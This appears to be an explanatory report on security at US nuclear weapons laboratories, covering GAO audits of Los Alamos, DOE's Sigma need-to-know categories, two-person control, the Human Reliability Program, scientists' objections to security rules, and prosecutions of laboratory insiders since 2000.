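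The laboratory had focused more on disks and documents than on other classified objects. It had about 60,000 classified weapon parts, and DOE's inspector general found in July 2007 that it was still not tracking all of them. It also did not take regular inventories of the parts or divide the duties of the people responsible for them, the same weaknesses it had already had with disks. GAO found that some parts were in unapproved containers and that the laboratory had no reliable way to check whether staff had fixed known problems.

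GAO also doubted the three methods meant to sustain the improvements. The work Bodman had ordered was due to be finished by December 2008, and the laboratory had planned nothing long-term to follow it. The contractor's system for measuring its own performance was not fully running. The annual evaluations that set the contractor's fee did too little to reward lasting security improvements, although the fee was meant to be the new contract's main advantage.

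In September 2008 GAO told Congress that the laboratory's ability to sustain its security gains was "unproven", because another breach had occurred in 2006 despite reforms made after a serious incident in 2004. It added that NNSA's local office might not have enough staff or training to oversee security properly.

By then the classified network held data that had once been on disks, and GAO found problems there too. In 2009 it reported that each division secured its computers on the network in its own way, producing a "patchwork" of practices, according to Route Fifty's *Security lacking for Los Alamos classified network, GAO says* (2009). GAO saw at least short-term improvement over the previous two years, but as of February 2009 NNSA had the equivalent of only two full-time positions for overseeing this work.

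## Need-to-know categories and two-person control for weapons data

As Los Alamos moved classified data from disks to a network, security depended less on counting objects and more on deciding who could open each file. A clearance alone isn't enough to decide that. DOE officials told GAO for its 2023 audit that a significant percentage of the department's employees and contractors held clearances for nuclear secrets. Most of those people have no reason to see the inner workings of any particular warhead.

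### The Sigma categories in force

The Department of Energy (DOE) rewrote its rules on nuclear weapon data on 5 August 2026. *Control of Nuclear Weapon Data* (2026) defines this data as Restricted Data and Formerly Restricted Data about the design, manufacture, performance and use of nuclear weapons. Access to three subjects within this data requires separate approval.

| Category | What it covers | Who runs it |
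|---|---|---|
| Sigma 14 | Ways someone could set off a US weapon without authority, or block its authorized use | A federal use control coordinator, with a coordinator at each site |
| Sigma 15 | How the systems that prevent unauthorized use are designed and work | The same coordinators |
| Sigma 20 | "Crude, simple, or innovative" designs for improvised nuclear devices, and ways to make them | The Office of Nuclear Threat Science |

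Use control means the devices, such as a lock that needs a code, and procedures that let authorized people fire a weapon promptly and prevent or delay its use by anyone else. Sigma 14 and 15 therefore guard mainly against someone who gets hold of an American weapon, while Sigma 20 guards against a terrorist group trying to build its own.

The rules for Sigma 20 apply to new ideas as well as existing files. Under the Department of Energy's *Nuclear Counterterrorism* (2013), a physicist who thinks of a novel crude bomb may not develop it into a complete design without authorization, even as speculation. DOE does not publish the appendices that contain the detailed access procedures.

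### From thirteen categories to three

The Sigma system used to cover far more. The first category in a Department of Energy (1980) order was the theory and complete design of thermonuclear weapons. DOE added Sigma 14 and 15 in June 1994 (Department of Energy, 1999). After the Los Alamos drives went missing, GAO reported that DOE was revising the weapon data order to add controls, but the 1980 order stayed in force until 2011.

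Its replacement, the Department of Energy's *Control of Nuclear Weapon Data* (2011), abolished ten categories, which had covered subjects such as stockpile numbers, the metallurgy of weapon materials and the logistics of nuclear tests. DOE kept Sigma 14, 15 and 20 and created Sigma 18 for complete weapon designs and weapon design codes, the type of software Wen Ho Lee copied.

Sigma 18 did little to restrict the weapons laboratories' own staff. DOE presumed that any Q-cleared employee of the nuclear weapons complex with a need-to-know could see the material, and it did not manage the category as a separate program within the complex. Sigma 18 mainly restricted outsiders, such as Defense Department staff, who needed a Top Secret clearance and formal approval from NNSA.

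DOE abolished Sigma 18 in August 2026 without giving a reason in the order. The change makes little difference to a designer at Los Alamos. An outsider no longer needs the extra approval to see a complete design, but must have a Top Secret clearance, two briefings and a need-to-know. The new order also requires Defense Department employees to hold a Top Secret clearance to see some critical design information that in 2011 they could see with a Secret clearance and a briefing.

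Fewer categories mean fewer approvals and fewer chances to mislabel data, and a category that nearly every designer could enter did not protect much. Dropping the central approval, however, removed a check on people from other agencies, whose need-to-know is hardest to judge. A laboratory knows what its own staff are working on, but it has to rely on another agency's account of why that agency's employee needs a design.

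### One file, from request to log

Suppose a Q-cleared designer at Sandia is refurbishing a warhead and needs a report on part of its use control system. The report is Secret Restricted Data and belongs to Sigma 15.

1. **Clearance.** Her Q makes her eligible for Secret Restricted Data. A colleague with an L could go no further.
2. **Sigma approval.** She applies for a Sigma 15 authorization. Under the Department of Energy's *Protection of Use Control Vulnerabilities and Designs* (2026), Sandia's use control coordinator can approve it if she has a "general need to know", meaning that her duties require this kind of information. The authorization is hers alone. The 2011 order spelled out that managers could not grant one to a whole division or to all engineers.
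3. **Need-to-know.** The authorization does not entitle her to this report. Before anyone gives it to her or discusses it with her, she must also have a specific need-to-know for what it contains. If she asks for the matching report on a warhead she does not work on, the person who holds it should refuse, even though her clearance and authorization are the same.
4. **Vault or network.** A paper copy has a distinctive cover sheet and stays in an approved safe or vault, and only people with Sigma 15 authorization may have the combination. She can't leave it on her desk while she goes to lunch. An electronic copy must be on a network whose controls admit only people with the right clearance, Sigma authorization and need-to-know for that information. DOE bans Sigma data from SIPRNet, the Defense Department's Secret-level network.
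5. **Record.** The site keeps her Sigma authorization on file, and user activity monitoring records what she does on the classified system. DOE requires staff to account for every Top Secret item of weapon data. Her report is only Secret, so the record of who has held a paper copy depends more on the site's own security plan.

A Los Alamos physicist who wants the design of a warhead's primary does not need Sigma authorization, because the design no longer has a Sigma category. Access depends on a Q clearance and one person's decision about need-to-know.

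DOE defines need to know as a judgment that someone requires specific classified information "to perform or assist in a lawful and authorized government function". The definition is clear but hard to apply. The person who holds the file is often a colleague, who may not know enough about the requester's project to refuse and has little to gain from arguing. Managers can also grant access too broadly. For example, nobody could have justified Lee's need for every document in the X Division vault.

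Older documents may also lack the right markings. Sigma 14 and 15 date from 1994, so a report from the 1960s on the same subject may have no Sigma marking. DOE requires staff to mark such a document properly when they open it, but that is too late to restrict who opens it first. The PARD (Protect as Restricted Data) designation on Lee's files left a similar gap.

### Two people and one object

DOE and NNSA do not leave one person alone with a nuclear explosive. GAO describes a rule that requires both people to have an unobstructed view of the item, so two technicians on opposite sides of a wall do not meet it unless both can see the item.

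Two-person control comes from weapons handling, where one person acting alone could steal, damage or detonate a weapon. An older Department of Energy order required measures to keep control of every nuclear explosive throughout its life, to regain control if it was lost, and to prevent deliberate unauthorized use. Vetting can't do this by itself because it will sometimes clear the wrong person, whereas two-person control works even when nobody knows who that person is.

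Suppose one authorized technician in 1,000 would steal material if left alone with it. If managers pair technicians at random, the chance that both members of a pair are thieves is one in a million. The real chance is higher, since friends may ask to work together and a thief can recruit or intimidate a partner. The second person also has to understand the job well enough to tell a normal disassembly step from sabotage.

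Two-person control suits physical objects because they are in one place, take effort to move and are noticeably missing when taken. A file can be copied in seconds while the original stays in place, and someone watching the screen sees only a command or a progress bar. Wen Ho Lee made most of his tapes on a colleague's tape drive, and the colleague knew he was using it, but that didn't stop him.

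Two-person control also becomes less practical as the number of actions grows. A team might take a warhead apart over several days, and the expense of having a second technician watch is small compared with the risk. But a designer may open dozens of files in a morning, and a second designer who checked each one would have no time for other work. For data, the rule makes more sense for rare actions such as exporting a large collection of files. Proposals for protecting AI model weights include the same idea.

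### Administrators and bulk copying

Need-to-know is awkward to apply to system administrators, who often need access to files to back them up or repair the system but rarely need to read them.

The Department of Energy (DOE) requires controls for Sigma 14 and 15 data on computers equivalent to those for paper. Read strictly, this means an administrator who can open a Sigma 15 directory needs the same authorization as someone who knows the combination to a Sigma 15 safe. The DOE order leaves the details to each site's security plan. DOE also includes administrators of classified systems in its random polygraph pool, and user activity monitoring covers them along with everyone else.

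These measures are weaker than two-person control because an administrator can still act alone unless the site's plan also requires a second person to approve certain actions. Authorization and polygraphs are forms of vetting, and monitoring usually reveals a theft after it has begun.

Access checks may not prevent bulk copying, because the person may be allowed to see each file. The network checks whether a user has the right to open a file, but not whether the user has a good reason to open 5,000 in a week. Los Alamos addressed part of this problem by disabling ports and removing drives from desktop machines. The Department of Energy also requires staff to keep multiple copies to a minimum and destroy obsolete material, which leaves less to steal.

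A set of documents became Sigma 18 when together they gave the materials, masses and dimensions needed to copy a weapon, even if none of them qualified separately. But this rule governed marking and access, so it would have caught a thief's private collection only if someone had already noticed it. Detecting such a collection always depended on monitoring.

### Who is in the Human Reliability Program

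Two-person control assumes that both people are sober, alert and able to judge what they see. The Human Reliability Program, set out in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Human Reliability Program*, is meant to make sure of that. It covers federal and contractor employees whose jobs involve:

- access to Category I special nuclear material, meaning the amounts and forms most useful for a bomb, or responsibility for guarding or transporting it;
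- work with nuclear explosives or selected components;
- information about weaknesses in the systems that protect these items in transit;
- other duties that could seriously harm national security, if senior officials approve adding the job.

Before nominating a job for the program, managers must check whether tighter physical or administrative controls would make enrollment unnecessary. The program therefore mostly covers people who can handle something dangerous. A weapon designer who works only with data is not enrolled automatically, so Lee's access to the codes would not by itself have put him in the program.

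### The yearly checks

Everyone in the program needs a Q clearance and must be recertified at least every 12 months. Each year a supervisor reviews the person's behavior, a physician does a medical assessment, a manager weighs the results, and a security specialist reads the person's security file. The supervisor looks for signs such as recurring money problems, deceit, unusual stress, angry outbursts, and safety violations.

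A psychologist interviews each person every year. New candidates also take a written psychological test and repeat it every third year. Everyone is randomly tested for drugs and alcohol at least once a year, and failing to appear within two hours counts as refusing the test. People who work on nuclear explosives may not drink in the eight hours before a scheduled shift. Anyone with a confirmed breath alcohol result of 0.02 percent, a quarter of the usual American drink-driving limit, is sent home and must stay off these duties for at least 24 hours. Anyone who has used a hallucinogen in the past five years is ineligible.

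Between certifications, participants must report any condition that needs medication or treatment, and any worrying behavior by a certified colleague. After five consecutive days of sick leave, they must see one of the program's medical staff before returning to normal duties.

The base-rate problem that undermines polygraph screening is milder here. Illness, drinking and exhaustion are far more common than espionage, so a larger share of the warnings will be real. The program probably does more to prevent accidents and impaired judgment than to catch spies, who may show none of these problems.

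### Removal and appeal

A supervisor who reasonably believes that an employee is unreliable must take the employee off these duties immediately. The employee also may not enter the areas that hold weapons material, even with an escort. The supervisor has 24 hours to notify the official who manages the program, and that official has five business days to notify the employee in writing.

Removal can also start with the employee. Suppose a technician at Pantex tells the site physician that he has begun taking medicine for anxiety. If the physician thinks the medicine could affect his work, she recommends temporary removal, and the program's management official decides whether to agree. The technician can return after the physician recommends it in writing.

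Temporary removal is a precaution, not a finding that the person is unfit, and is not in itself a reason to cut pay or benefits. If the concern remains, the file goes to a certifying official and then to the senior federal manager at the site, who can reinstate the employee, extend the removal or revoke the certification. An employee who loses certification receives a letter explaining the reasons and the options for review.

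The employee can ask for reconsideration or for a hearing. According to PocketLaw's *Procedures*, the appeal goes through DOE's Office of Hearings and Appeals and includes a decision by an administrative judge. An under secretary makes the final decision and can overturn the revocation. DOE's *Human Reliability Program* (2018) clarified the burden of proof at these hearings, but the employee still starts at a disadvantage because officials must resolve any doubt in favor of security or safety.

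The program also has a stricter standard than the clearance system. DOE can decide that a concern about someone's debts or drinking does not justify revoking a Q clearance, and still deny certification because of the same concern.

The program depends on employees reporting their own illnesses and their friends' troubles, but they can lose an assignment for being honest. Protecting their pay during temporary removal helps, but some people will probably still avoid treatment or hide it. The intrusion seems justified for someone who handles nuclear explosives, but it would be much harder to justify for everyone who reads weapon reports.

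Under the Department of Energy's *Zero-Based Regulating* (2026), the Human Reliability Program rule would expire after five years unless the secretary extends it. The rule on civil penalties for mishandling classified information would expire after one year. DOE scheduled these changes for 13 July 2026 and said it would withdraw any part that drew significant objections. It also promised to seek public comment before letting any rule lapse.

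### Delay, duplication and missing critics

Limits on access slow people down. Under the 2011 order, someone from outside the weapons complex generally had to request access at least 15 working days before a visit. A designer who needs a Sigma authorization has to wait for a coordinator. Designers also can't ask for reports they don't know exist, so two teams can spend months solving the same problem.

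The loss of criticism may be more serious. Without nuclear tests, the laboratories depend heavily on other experts to find mistakes in calculations, and Livermore's designers can't challenge Los Alamos work they aren't allowed to see. That is a good reason for DOE's presumption that Q-cleared staff with a need-to-know could see complete designs without each having to apply.

There are far more opinions than measurements of the delay and duplicated work that need-to-know restrictions cause. Szilard opposed the restrictions, and his figure for the wartime delay was a guess. The estimates for the 2004 shutdown at Los Alamos are for stopping work, not for restricting who sees it. The two orders of August 2026 include no estimate of delay or duplicated work.

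DOE could measure some of the delay fairly easily, since sites already document each Sigma authorization and could also record when the person applied. Duplicated work is harder to count because the people best placed to notice it would need access to both projects.

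## Scientists' objections to security rules and the reviews that tested them

Besides complaining about delay, many scientists at the weapons laboratories argued after the Wen Ho Lee case and the loss of two hard drives at Los Alamos that new security rules were driving out talent, punishing people who reported mistakes and adding paperwork without improving security. Security officials and several outside reviewers blamed the scientists, who in their view treated the rules as optional.

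### The case against the scientists

The Rudman panel wrote in 1999 that DOE embodied "science at its best and security of secrets at its worst", a passage reprinted in AIP's *Science and Security at the Weapons Labs* (1999). According to Nextgov's *Report berates DOE lab security* (1999), the panel found that midlevel managers had responded to the Chinese spying scandal with a "business as usual" attitude. Foreigners from sensitive countries could still dial in to laboratory networks unmonitored.

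In *Secret costs* (Morgan, 2000), Gideon Rose of the Council on Foreign Relations said that scientists were "lax" because nobody had trained them to think like intelligence officers, but that this did not excuse failing to supervise them strictly.

Some Los Alamos employees defended the delay in reporting the missing drives. Baker and Hamilton took this as a sign that the employees either misunderstood the security rules or did not respect them.

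The government had caused some of the laxity itself. In July 2000 two senior DOE officials told Congress that it was partly due to a government-wide decision in the early 1990s to drop strict sign-in and sign-out records for classified documents. A Los Alamos spokesman told Morgan that the laboratory would prefer strict accountability. One employee told Baker and Hamilton that the laboratory had objected to all the recent relaxations. Another wanted people with L clearances out of the building so that colleagues could speak freely. Employees had an interest in blaming Washington, but these statements suggest that some of them did not regard security as optional.

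### How weapons scientists think about secrecy

Hugh Gusterson, an anthropologist, began fieldwork at Livermore in the 1980s and published it as *Nuclear Rites* (1996). He described the clearance process as a kind of initiation, and keeping secrets as part of what makes someone a weapons scientist. A new physicist waits while investigators question friends and neighbors, then joins a group whose members share secrets they can't tell their families.

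Staff reacted strongly to the security crackdown. John Browne, the Los Alamos director, told members of Congress in August 2000 that his employees "thought that their loyalty was being questioned" (Fleck, 2000, *Labs Report Hires, Morale Plummeting*).

However, the staff did not regard every rule as equally important. Gusterson told Morgan that every scientist at the laboratory probably cut a corner now and then. He compared this to driving 65 miles an hour in a 55 zone, and Lee's copying to driving 120. He knew nobody at the laboratory who thought the copying was acceptable.

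This informal scale is sensible, but it leaves each scientist to decide which rules are safe to bend. Jessica Quintana took classified files home to catch up on work, and she may well have thought of that as a minor violation.

The new rules also interfered with ordinary work. Gusterson said that Los Alamos had removed floppy drives and that employees had to turn off their computers and lock their safes whenever they went to the bathroom. Baker and Hamilton confirmed that this kept some employees from running programs they needed, because the programs took longer than the time between bathroom breaks. They also found that rules changed often, sometimes in response to the press or Congress, and that sub-units of the laboratory made up their own.

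### The Hamre commission

In October 2000, Energy Secretary Bill Richardson authorized a Commission on Science and Security led by John Hamre, a former deputy secretary of defense. Richardson's successor, Spencer Abraham, continued the commission and asked it to reject the idea that tighter security had to mean worse science. Its 19 members included former CIA director William Webster and James Schlesinger, who had run both the CIA and the Defense Department, so it did not speak only for scientists.

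In its May 2002 final report, the Commission on Science and Security concluded that the way DOE ran security was putting both its secrets and its research at risk. It found no scientist who thought protecting secrets was unimportant and no security official who thought scientists could do without outside colleagues. The two groups disagreed about what needed protection, how much it needed and how to provide it.

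In *Science and Security at Risk*, published in *Issues in Science and Technology*, Hamre described a breakdown in trust between scientists and security staff. Security staff believed they could not trust scientists without detailed rules, and scientists believed security staff cared more about demonstrating compliance than protecting secrets. Both beliefs had become partly self-fulfilling.

Hamre argued that DOE had a few very sensitive "islands" in an "ocean" of unclassified research, and that it was protecting the islands badly because it was trying to protect the whole ocean. After the Los Alamos scandals, DOE had adopted new security measures and applied them across the department, including at laboratories that did no classified work. It also had no method for comparing risks, so the commission concluded that DOE's overall security spending had "no underlying rationale".

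The commission recommended that DOE:

- rank its assets by risk and protect the most sensitive ones most heavily;
- make each laboratory director responsible for both science and security;
- stop using vague labels for sensitive unclassified information;
- use polygraphs mainly for investigations, and only sparingly for screening;
- define its "zero tolerance" policy so that it left room for judgment.

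The commission's finding that DOE could not rank its own risks is its strongest, because without a ranking the department could not know whether a new rule was worth imposing. Its evidence that security was damaging science is weaker, since it relied largely on visits and discussions rather than measurements of lost work.

Hamre wrote that if the government grants a scientist a clearance, it should trust that person's judgment, but that the laboratories should check that trust from time to time in open, selective and unobtrusive ways. A clearance does not guarantee that someone can be trusted, since Klaus Fuchs held one while passing atomic secrets to the Soviet Union.

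According to AIP, DOE said it had begun to implement 39 of the 45 recommendations. Progress was slow and uneven. DOE did not end routine polygraph screening until 2006. In 2004, Los Alamos halted its office work along with its plutonium work, although the commission had called for ranking risks.

### Hiring and resignations

Scientists predicted that the crackdown would drive people away. In August 2000 a Sandia vice president, Joan Woodard, said the laboratory had hired fewer than 100 people that year, down from more than 400 the year before. She blamed budget problems for the drop but said polygraphs, travel restrictions and spy scandals had hurt morale. Private companies were also offering graduates stock options at the height of the technology boom.

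Los Alamos had similar trouble separating the causes of a decline in postdoctoral researchers. In *Laboratory Report*, Browne (2001) told a Senate subcommittee that the number paid from the laboratory's own research fund had fallen 38 percent in fiscal year 2000. He blamed a cut in the fund and a shortage of qualified applicants, which the laboratory assumed was due to bad publicity.

Congress had reduced the share of the budget that laboratories could put into such research from 6 percent to 4 percent. If postdoctoral jobs had fallen in proportion, this cut alone would explain a drop of about one third, and publicity may have caused the rest of the decline. The total number of postdoctoral researchers was still down 25 percent in 2001 but seemed to be recovering.

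Resignations are harder to count. Livermore's director, Bruce Tarter, said in June 1999 that none of its 7,000 employees had quit because of the spying allegations, according to the Los Angeles Times. He was speaking only weeks after the Cox report, too soon for most people to have found another job. A year later, a Los Alamos employee told Baker and Hamilton that the emphasis on punishment had driven away half the laboratory's computing-science staff in three years. The employee gave no evidence that this was the cause, and computer scientists were also leaving many other employers for start-ups in those years.

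Departures after the 2004 shutdown would be an even poorer test, because the contract to run Los Alamos changed hands in 2006 and staff had to decide whether to retire from the University of California or move to a new employer with a different pension plan.

The claim that security rules drove out talent is plausible but unproven. Still, even modest losses could have hurt weapons design, because the average Los Alamos weapon designer was 54 in 2001 and new designers take years to train.

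### Asian American scientists and the boycott

The evidence is better for Asian American scientists. In early 2000 two academic organizations, Asian Pacific Americans in Higher Education and the Association for Asian American Studies, urged Asian Americans not to apply for jobs at the weapons laboratories. CBS News' *Wen Ho Lee Backlash At Weapons Labs* reported that Richard Mah, a senior manager at Los Alamos, said the boycott had greatly affected the laboratory's ability to hire them. His account is fairly strong evidence because a laboratory manager had little reason to exaggerate the boycott's success.

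The historian Iris Chang wrote, in a passage reproduced by Seton Hall University, that no Chinese graduate student from China, Taiwan or the United States applied for the top Los Alamos postdoctoral fellowships in February 2000. Previously, she wrote, about half of the ten finalists would have been ethnic Chinese. Chang was sympathetic to the boycott, and she compared applicants with finalists, but budget cuts would not easily explain a fall to zero.

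She also described the case of Feng Gai, a protein scientist. DOE told him to stay home while Los Alamos set up a new screening system for foreigners, and the University of Pennsylvania hired him and gave him a $400,000 laboratory. Los Alamos lost him because of the rules, although his work on diseases such as Alzheimer's was far from weapon design.

Official inquiries reached different conclusions about conditions inside the laboratories. DOE's Task Force Against Racial Profiling collected many reports of bias. The Los Alamos section of its *Final Report* (2000) is titled "Sins of Omission, Not Sins of Commission". The department's inspector general then examined security clearance decisions and found no evidence of unfair treatment based on national origin.

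*Investigation Finds No Bias Against Asians in U.S. Labs* (Glanz, 2001) reports that the inspector general had reviewed only four cases. DOE's ombudsman, Jeremy Wu, had heard other complaints but would not identify the scientists because he had promised confidentiality. The finding therefore covers four clearance decisions and is weak evidence of how common bias was. Aaron Lai, a Taiwan-born climate researcher at Los Alamos, said that clearance procedures had since improved, but that his Asian colleagues would agree there had been "very strong bias".

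Pay and promotion data were mixed. GAO reported in 2002 that minority staff generally won management promotions at no less than 80 percent of the rate for white men, a common threshold for spotting possible discrimination. The laboratories' records were too limited for GAO to tell whether minority applicants were as likely as white men to be hired. The Berkeley Daily Planet (2002) reported that Los Alamos and Livermore disputed GAO's methods.

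Hundreds of Asian American employees brought a class action against Livermore in March 2002. That month the laboratories offered to change their hiring and promotion practices if the boycott ended, but in June the boycott's leader, L. Ling-chi Wang, was still waiting for final approval of the agreement.

The South China Morning Post reported that winners from Los Alamos had almost disappeared from an annual award for Asian American engineers that DOE-funded laboratories and defense contractors once dominated. This is weak evidence of a lasting effect. Winners from Lockheed Martin, which ran Sandia until 2017 and had sponsored the award ceremony, disappeared too, so the change may reflect which employers nominated people. Asian American scientists also had newer reasons to stay away, including the Justice Department's China Initiative.

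### The National Academies' reviews

If security rules had seriously damaged the laboratories, the quality of their work should eventually have suffered. Congress asked the National Research Council to review that quality. The first review, *Managing for High-Quality Science and Engineering at the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2012), found that poor relations between NNSA and the laboratories threatened it. According to Lab Manager, staff were still strongly committed to their work. The reviewers also judged that the laboratories' security systems had improved enough to no longer need special attention.

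The second review examined the research itself. Its committee called the laboratories' science and engineering "healthy and vibrant", according to *New report reviews science and engineering quality at national security laboratories* (2013). The committee found no quality problem that would prevent the laboratories from certifying the weapons, but it identified several issues that could erode their work.

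The worst predictions of 2000 did not come true, including one employee's warning to Baker and Hamilton that the laboratory was in a "death spiral". But the reviewers could not tell what the laboratories would have been like if the discouraged applicants had come.

Later reviewers heard similar complaints. The National Academies' *Report 4 on Tracking and Assessing Governance and Management Reform* (2020) found that staff were under stress, that bureaucracy was too burdensome and that managers did not seem fully aware of it. According to Defense Daily, the panel also suggested a regular job-satisfaction survey modeled on the one for federal employees. Such a survey would have been useful in 1999, when people on both sides argued about morale mostly from anecdotes.

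Most of these complaints concerned bureaucracy in general, including safety and financial rules. Few of the findings isolate the effect of security.

### The reporting problem

The scientists' most important argument was that severe punishment could harm security. Employees who fear it may hide an honest mistake, and the security staff then lose the chance to limit the damage. Baker and Hamilton thought this had begun at Los Alamos, where FBI agents were questioning staff and some employees had taken second mortgages to pay lawyers.

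One employee said that DOE's Albuquerque office had encouraged people to report more violations three or four years earlier, but that after reports "shot up", officials "started coming after us". Another said, "I ain't gonna talk to anybody". A third summed up the policy as "Zero infractions, zero tolerance, zero work, zero IQ."

Nobody has shown from DOE data that this happened on a large scale. Browne reported in 2001 that security incidents were down from the previous year, but recorded incidents fall both when people become more careful and when they stop reporting. If employees make 100 mistakes in a year and report 60, then make 90 and report 30 after a crackdown, recorded incidents fall by half while actual mistakes fall by only a tenth.

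Investigators could separate the two effects by comparing the mistakes employees report with those that inspectors or monitoring software find independently. If reports fell while inspectors kept finding as many problems as before, fear would be the likely reason. GAO's published incident totals don't allow that comparison.

The problem can also affect whole laboratories. In 2015 a commission on DOE's laboratories concluded that poor trust might lead contractors to hide emerging problems from the department, which would then impose more controls. According to POGO, reviewers estimated that the commission was the 55th of its kind.

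Graded penalties are meant to separate honest mistakes from deliberate violations. An employee who forgets to lock a safe and reports it might get retraining, while one who lies about it could lose their clearance. DOE's penalty policy already gives contractors an incentive to report, since officials can reduce a fine if the company finds and promptly reports its own violation. The employee who made the mistake is usually the first to know about it but may get no such benefit.

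Penalties for security incidents would do more to encourage reporting if they depended mainly on intent and on how quickly the person came forward. DOE's 2026 security order sorts incidents by outcome, which makes sense for deciding how urgently to respond. But if punishment follows the same scale, the employee who made the most damaging honest mistake has the most reason to hide it.

Leniency can also help a thief, who can claim to have made a mistake. Security staff therefore still need to investigate reported incidents and should count repeated "mistakes" against the person who makes them.

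The 2026 order adopts much of what the Hamre commission wanted 24 years earlier by letting sites tailor their security plans. Judging those plans requires experienced federal officials, however, and federal staffing has been unsettled. In February 2025 NNSA dismissed some of its probationary employees and reversed most of the dismissals within days.

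## Prosecutions of laboratory insiders since 2000

Most insiders who break security rules face retraining, dismissal or the loss of a clearance, but a few face criminal charges. The table lists public cases since 2000 in which prosecutors accused a current or former DOE worker of mishandling secrets, helping a foreign power or armed group, or lying about foreign ties. It leaves out ordinary fraud and bribery.

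| Person | Site | Taken or offered | How the case began | Charge | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen Ho Lee | Los Alamos | Weapons codes copied to tape | FBI inquiry into the suspected W88 leak | Retaining national defense information | Guilty plea, 2000; 278 days already served |
| Jessica Quintana | Los Alamos | Classified pages and files taken home | Police drug raid on her home | Removing classified information (misdemeanor) | Guilty plea, 2007; two years' probation |
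| Roy Oakley | Former K-25 plant, Oak Ridge | Uranium enrichment parts, for $200,000 | French officials told the FBI, which ran a sting | Disclosing Restricted Data | Guilty plea, 2009; six years in prison |
| Pedro Mascheroni | Los Alamos (left in 1988) | Nuclear weapons data, offered to Venezuela | He contacted the Venezuelan embassy; FBI sting | Communicating Restricted Data, keeping secret papers, false statements and others | Guilty plea, 2013; five years |
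| Marjorie Mascheroni | Los Alamos | Helped with her husband's offer | Same sting | Conspiracy, false statements | Guilty plea, 2013; a year and a day |
| Jianyu Huang | Sandia | Government laptop taken to China | Unclear; customs officers seized the laptop | False statement, transporting stolen property | Guilty plea, 2014; a year and a day |
| Charles Eccleston | Former DOE employee | Email addresses, then a computer attack on DOE | He walked into a foreign embassy; FBI sting | Attempted computer intrusion and damage | Guilty plea, 2016; 18 months |
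| Turab Lookman | Los Alamos | Nothing | Unclear; he lied to a counterintelligence officer | False statement | Guilty plea, 2020; five years' probation, $75,000 fine |
| Portia Anyamba | Oak Ridge National Laboratory | Services to South African intelligence | Unclear; the FBI watched her meet an intelligence officer | Acting as a foreign agent, false statement | Guilty plea; six months, 2026 |
| Ashton Ellaboudy | Hanford | Allegedly, technical help for the Houthis | Information about his chemical purchases | Attempted support of a terrorist organization | Arrested October 2026; not convicted |

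The ten people account for nine cases because the Mascheronis worked together. Eight cases have ended, all in guilty pleas. The Lee, Quintana, Oakley and Mascheroni cases involved classified information. The FBI used undercover agents in the Oakley, Mascheroni and Eccleston cases. Four cases included convictions for false statements, and Lookman is the only person convicted solely of that offense.

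The most recent crime involving classified information in the table dates from 2009. Nine cases are too few to tell whether laboratories have since become better at protecting secrets, thieves have become better at avoiding detection, or prosecutors have turned to charges that are easier to prove.

### Offers to foreign governments

Roy Oakley was a laborer and escort for Bechtel Jacobs, the contractor cleaning up the closed K-25 uranium enrichment plant at Oak Ridge. The plant had pumped uranium gas through porous barriers, which let slightly more of the lighter uranium-235 atoms through. In 2006 Oakley smuggled out six pieces of old equipment he was supposed to break up for disposal, including three barrier tubes about four inches long. A prosecutor told CBS News that the United States no longer used the technology but other countries could.

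Oakley telephoned French consulates in Atlanta and Chicago and the French embassy in Washington, according to World Nuclear News' *Proliferating janitor pleads guilty*. France had mastered uranium enrichment 40 years earlier, and its officials told the FBI at once. In January 2007 an undercover agent posing as a foreign official gave Oakley $200,000 in cash for the parts. Oakley confessed when FBI agents confronted him, according to SpaceWar's *Former Employee Pleads Guilty To Leaking Nuclear Secrets* (2009).

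The indictment of Oakley, summarized in the Department of Justice's *Former Oak Ridge Bechtel Jacobs Employee Charged with Violating Atomic Energy Act* (2007), treated the tubes as equipment that incorporated Restricted Data. Prosecutors used a provision with a ten-year maximum sentence that applies to someone who has "reason to believe" that the data will be used to injure the United States or help a foreign nation. The plea agreement called for six years in prison, according to Dark Reading's *Former Energy Worker Admits Trying To Sell Nuclear Secrets*, and UEW Health, a company website, reports that Oakley received that sentence.

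Pedro Leonardo Mascheroni, an Argentine-born physicist, had much more to sell. He worked at Los Alamos from 1979 to 1988, mostly in X Division, where Lee also worked. According to the prosecution's *United States' Sentencing Memorandum as to Defendant Pedro Leonardo Mascheroni* (2015), he lobbied Congress for years after leaving to get a hearing on his scientific ideas, and he often threatened to work for a foreign power if he did not get one. It also reports that Charles Cranfill, a Los Alamos scientist who had worked with him, warned him more than once that he was playing with fire.

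In late 2007 Mascheroni visited the Venezuelan embassy in Washington and emailed its staff that he had worked in the division that designs nuclear weapons. The following March he met "Luis Jimenez", an FBI agent posing as a Venezuelan official. He told the agent he could help Venezuela build a bomb within ten years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Couple charged with trying to sell nuclear material* (2010). He wrote documents in code, called himself "Luke" and took $20,000 in cash. The FBI also gave him a bank statement showing a payment of more than $400,000.

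The material Mascheroni handed over included Secret Restricted Data on explosive yields and quantities of nuclear material and high explosives. Prosecutors conceded that it included no blueprint for a weapon. David Crandall, a former chief scientist of NNSA, thought Mascheroni's program could work if a team of scientists developed it. The defense's classification expert thought the design was probably unworkable but accepted that some of the information would be useful to a country that wanted a bomb. The two views are compatible, since Mascheroni was offering to lead a program of up to 20 years and his first documents were only a sample.

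When FBI agents came to his house in October 2009, Mascheroni denied knowing Jimenez. About an hour and a half later, he suggested that he had wanted the FBI to notice him so that Congress would grant the hearing. He later claimed that he had been trying to talk Venezuela out of building a bomb. Agents also found classified papers in the house, some of them marked Secret. He argued that much of his information was already on the internet, but admitted in his plea agreement that publishing classified information does not declassify it.

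Marjorie Roxby Mascheroni had a clearance and worked at Los Alamos National Laboratory as a technical writer and editor until 2010. She admitted conspiring with her husband and lying to the FBI, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Los Alamos National Laboratory Worker Sentenced for Violating Atomic Energy Act* (2014).

The couple originally faced 22 counts and possible life sentences. The indictment accused them of intending to help a foreign nation, the kind of intent prosecutors had struggled to prove against Lee. In June 2013 they instead admitted having reason to believe the data would help Venezuela. Pedro Mascheroni's agreed sentencing range was 24 to 66 months, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Workers at Los Alamos National Laboratory Plead Guilty*.

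Prosecutors calculated that federal sentencing guidelines recommended 121 to 151 months for Mascheroni's false statements alone. The Department of Justice's *Former Los Alamos National Laboratory Scientist Sentenced to Prison* (2015) records that they asked for 66 months and the judge gave him 60. He was 79. Oakley's agreed term, for tubes from an obsolete plant, was a year longer, so the sentences are a poor guide to how sensitive the material was.

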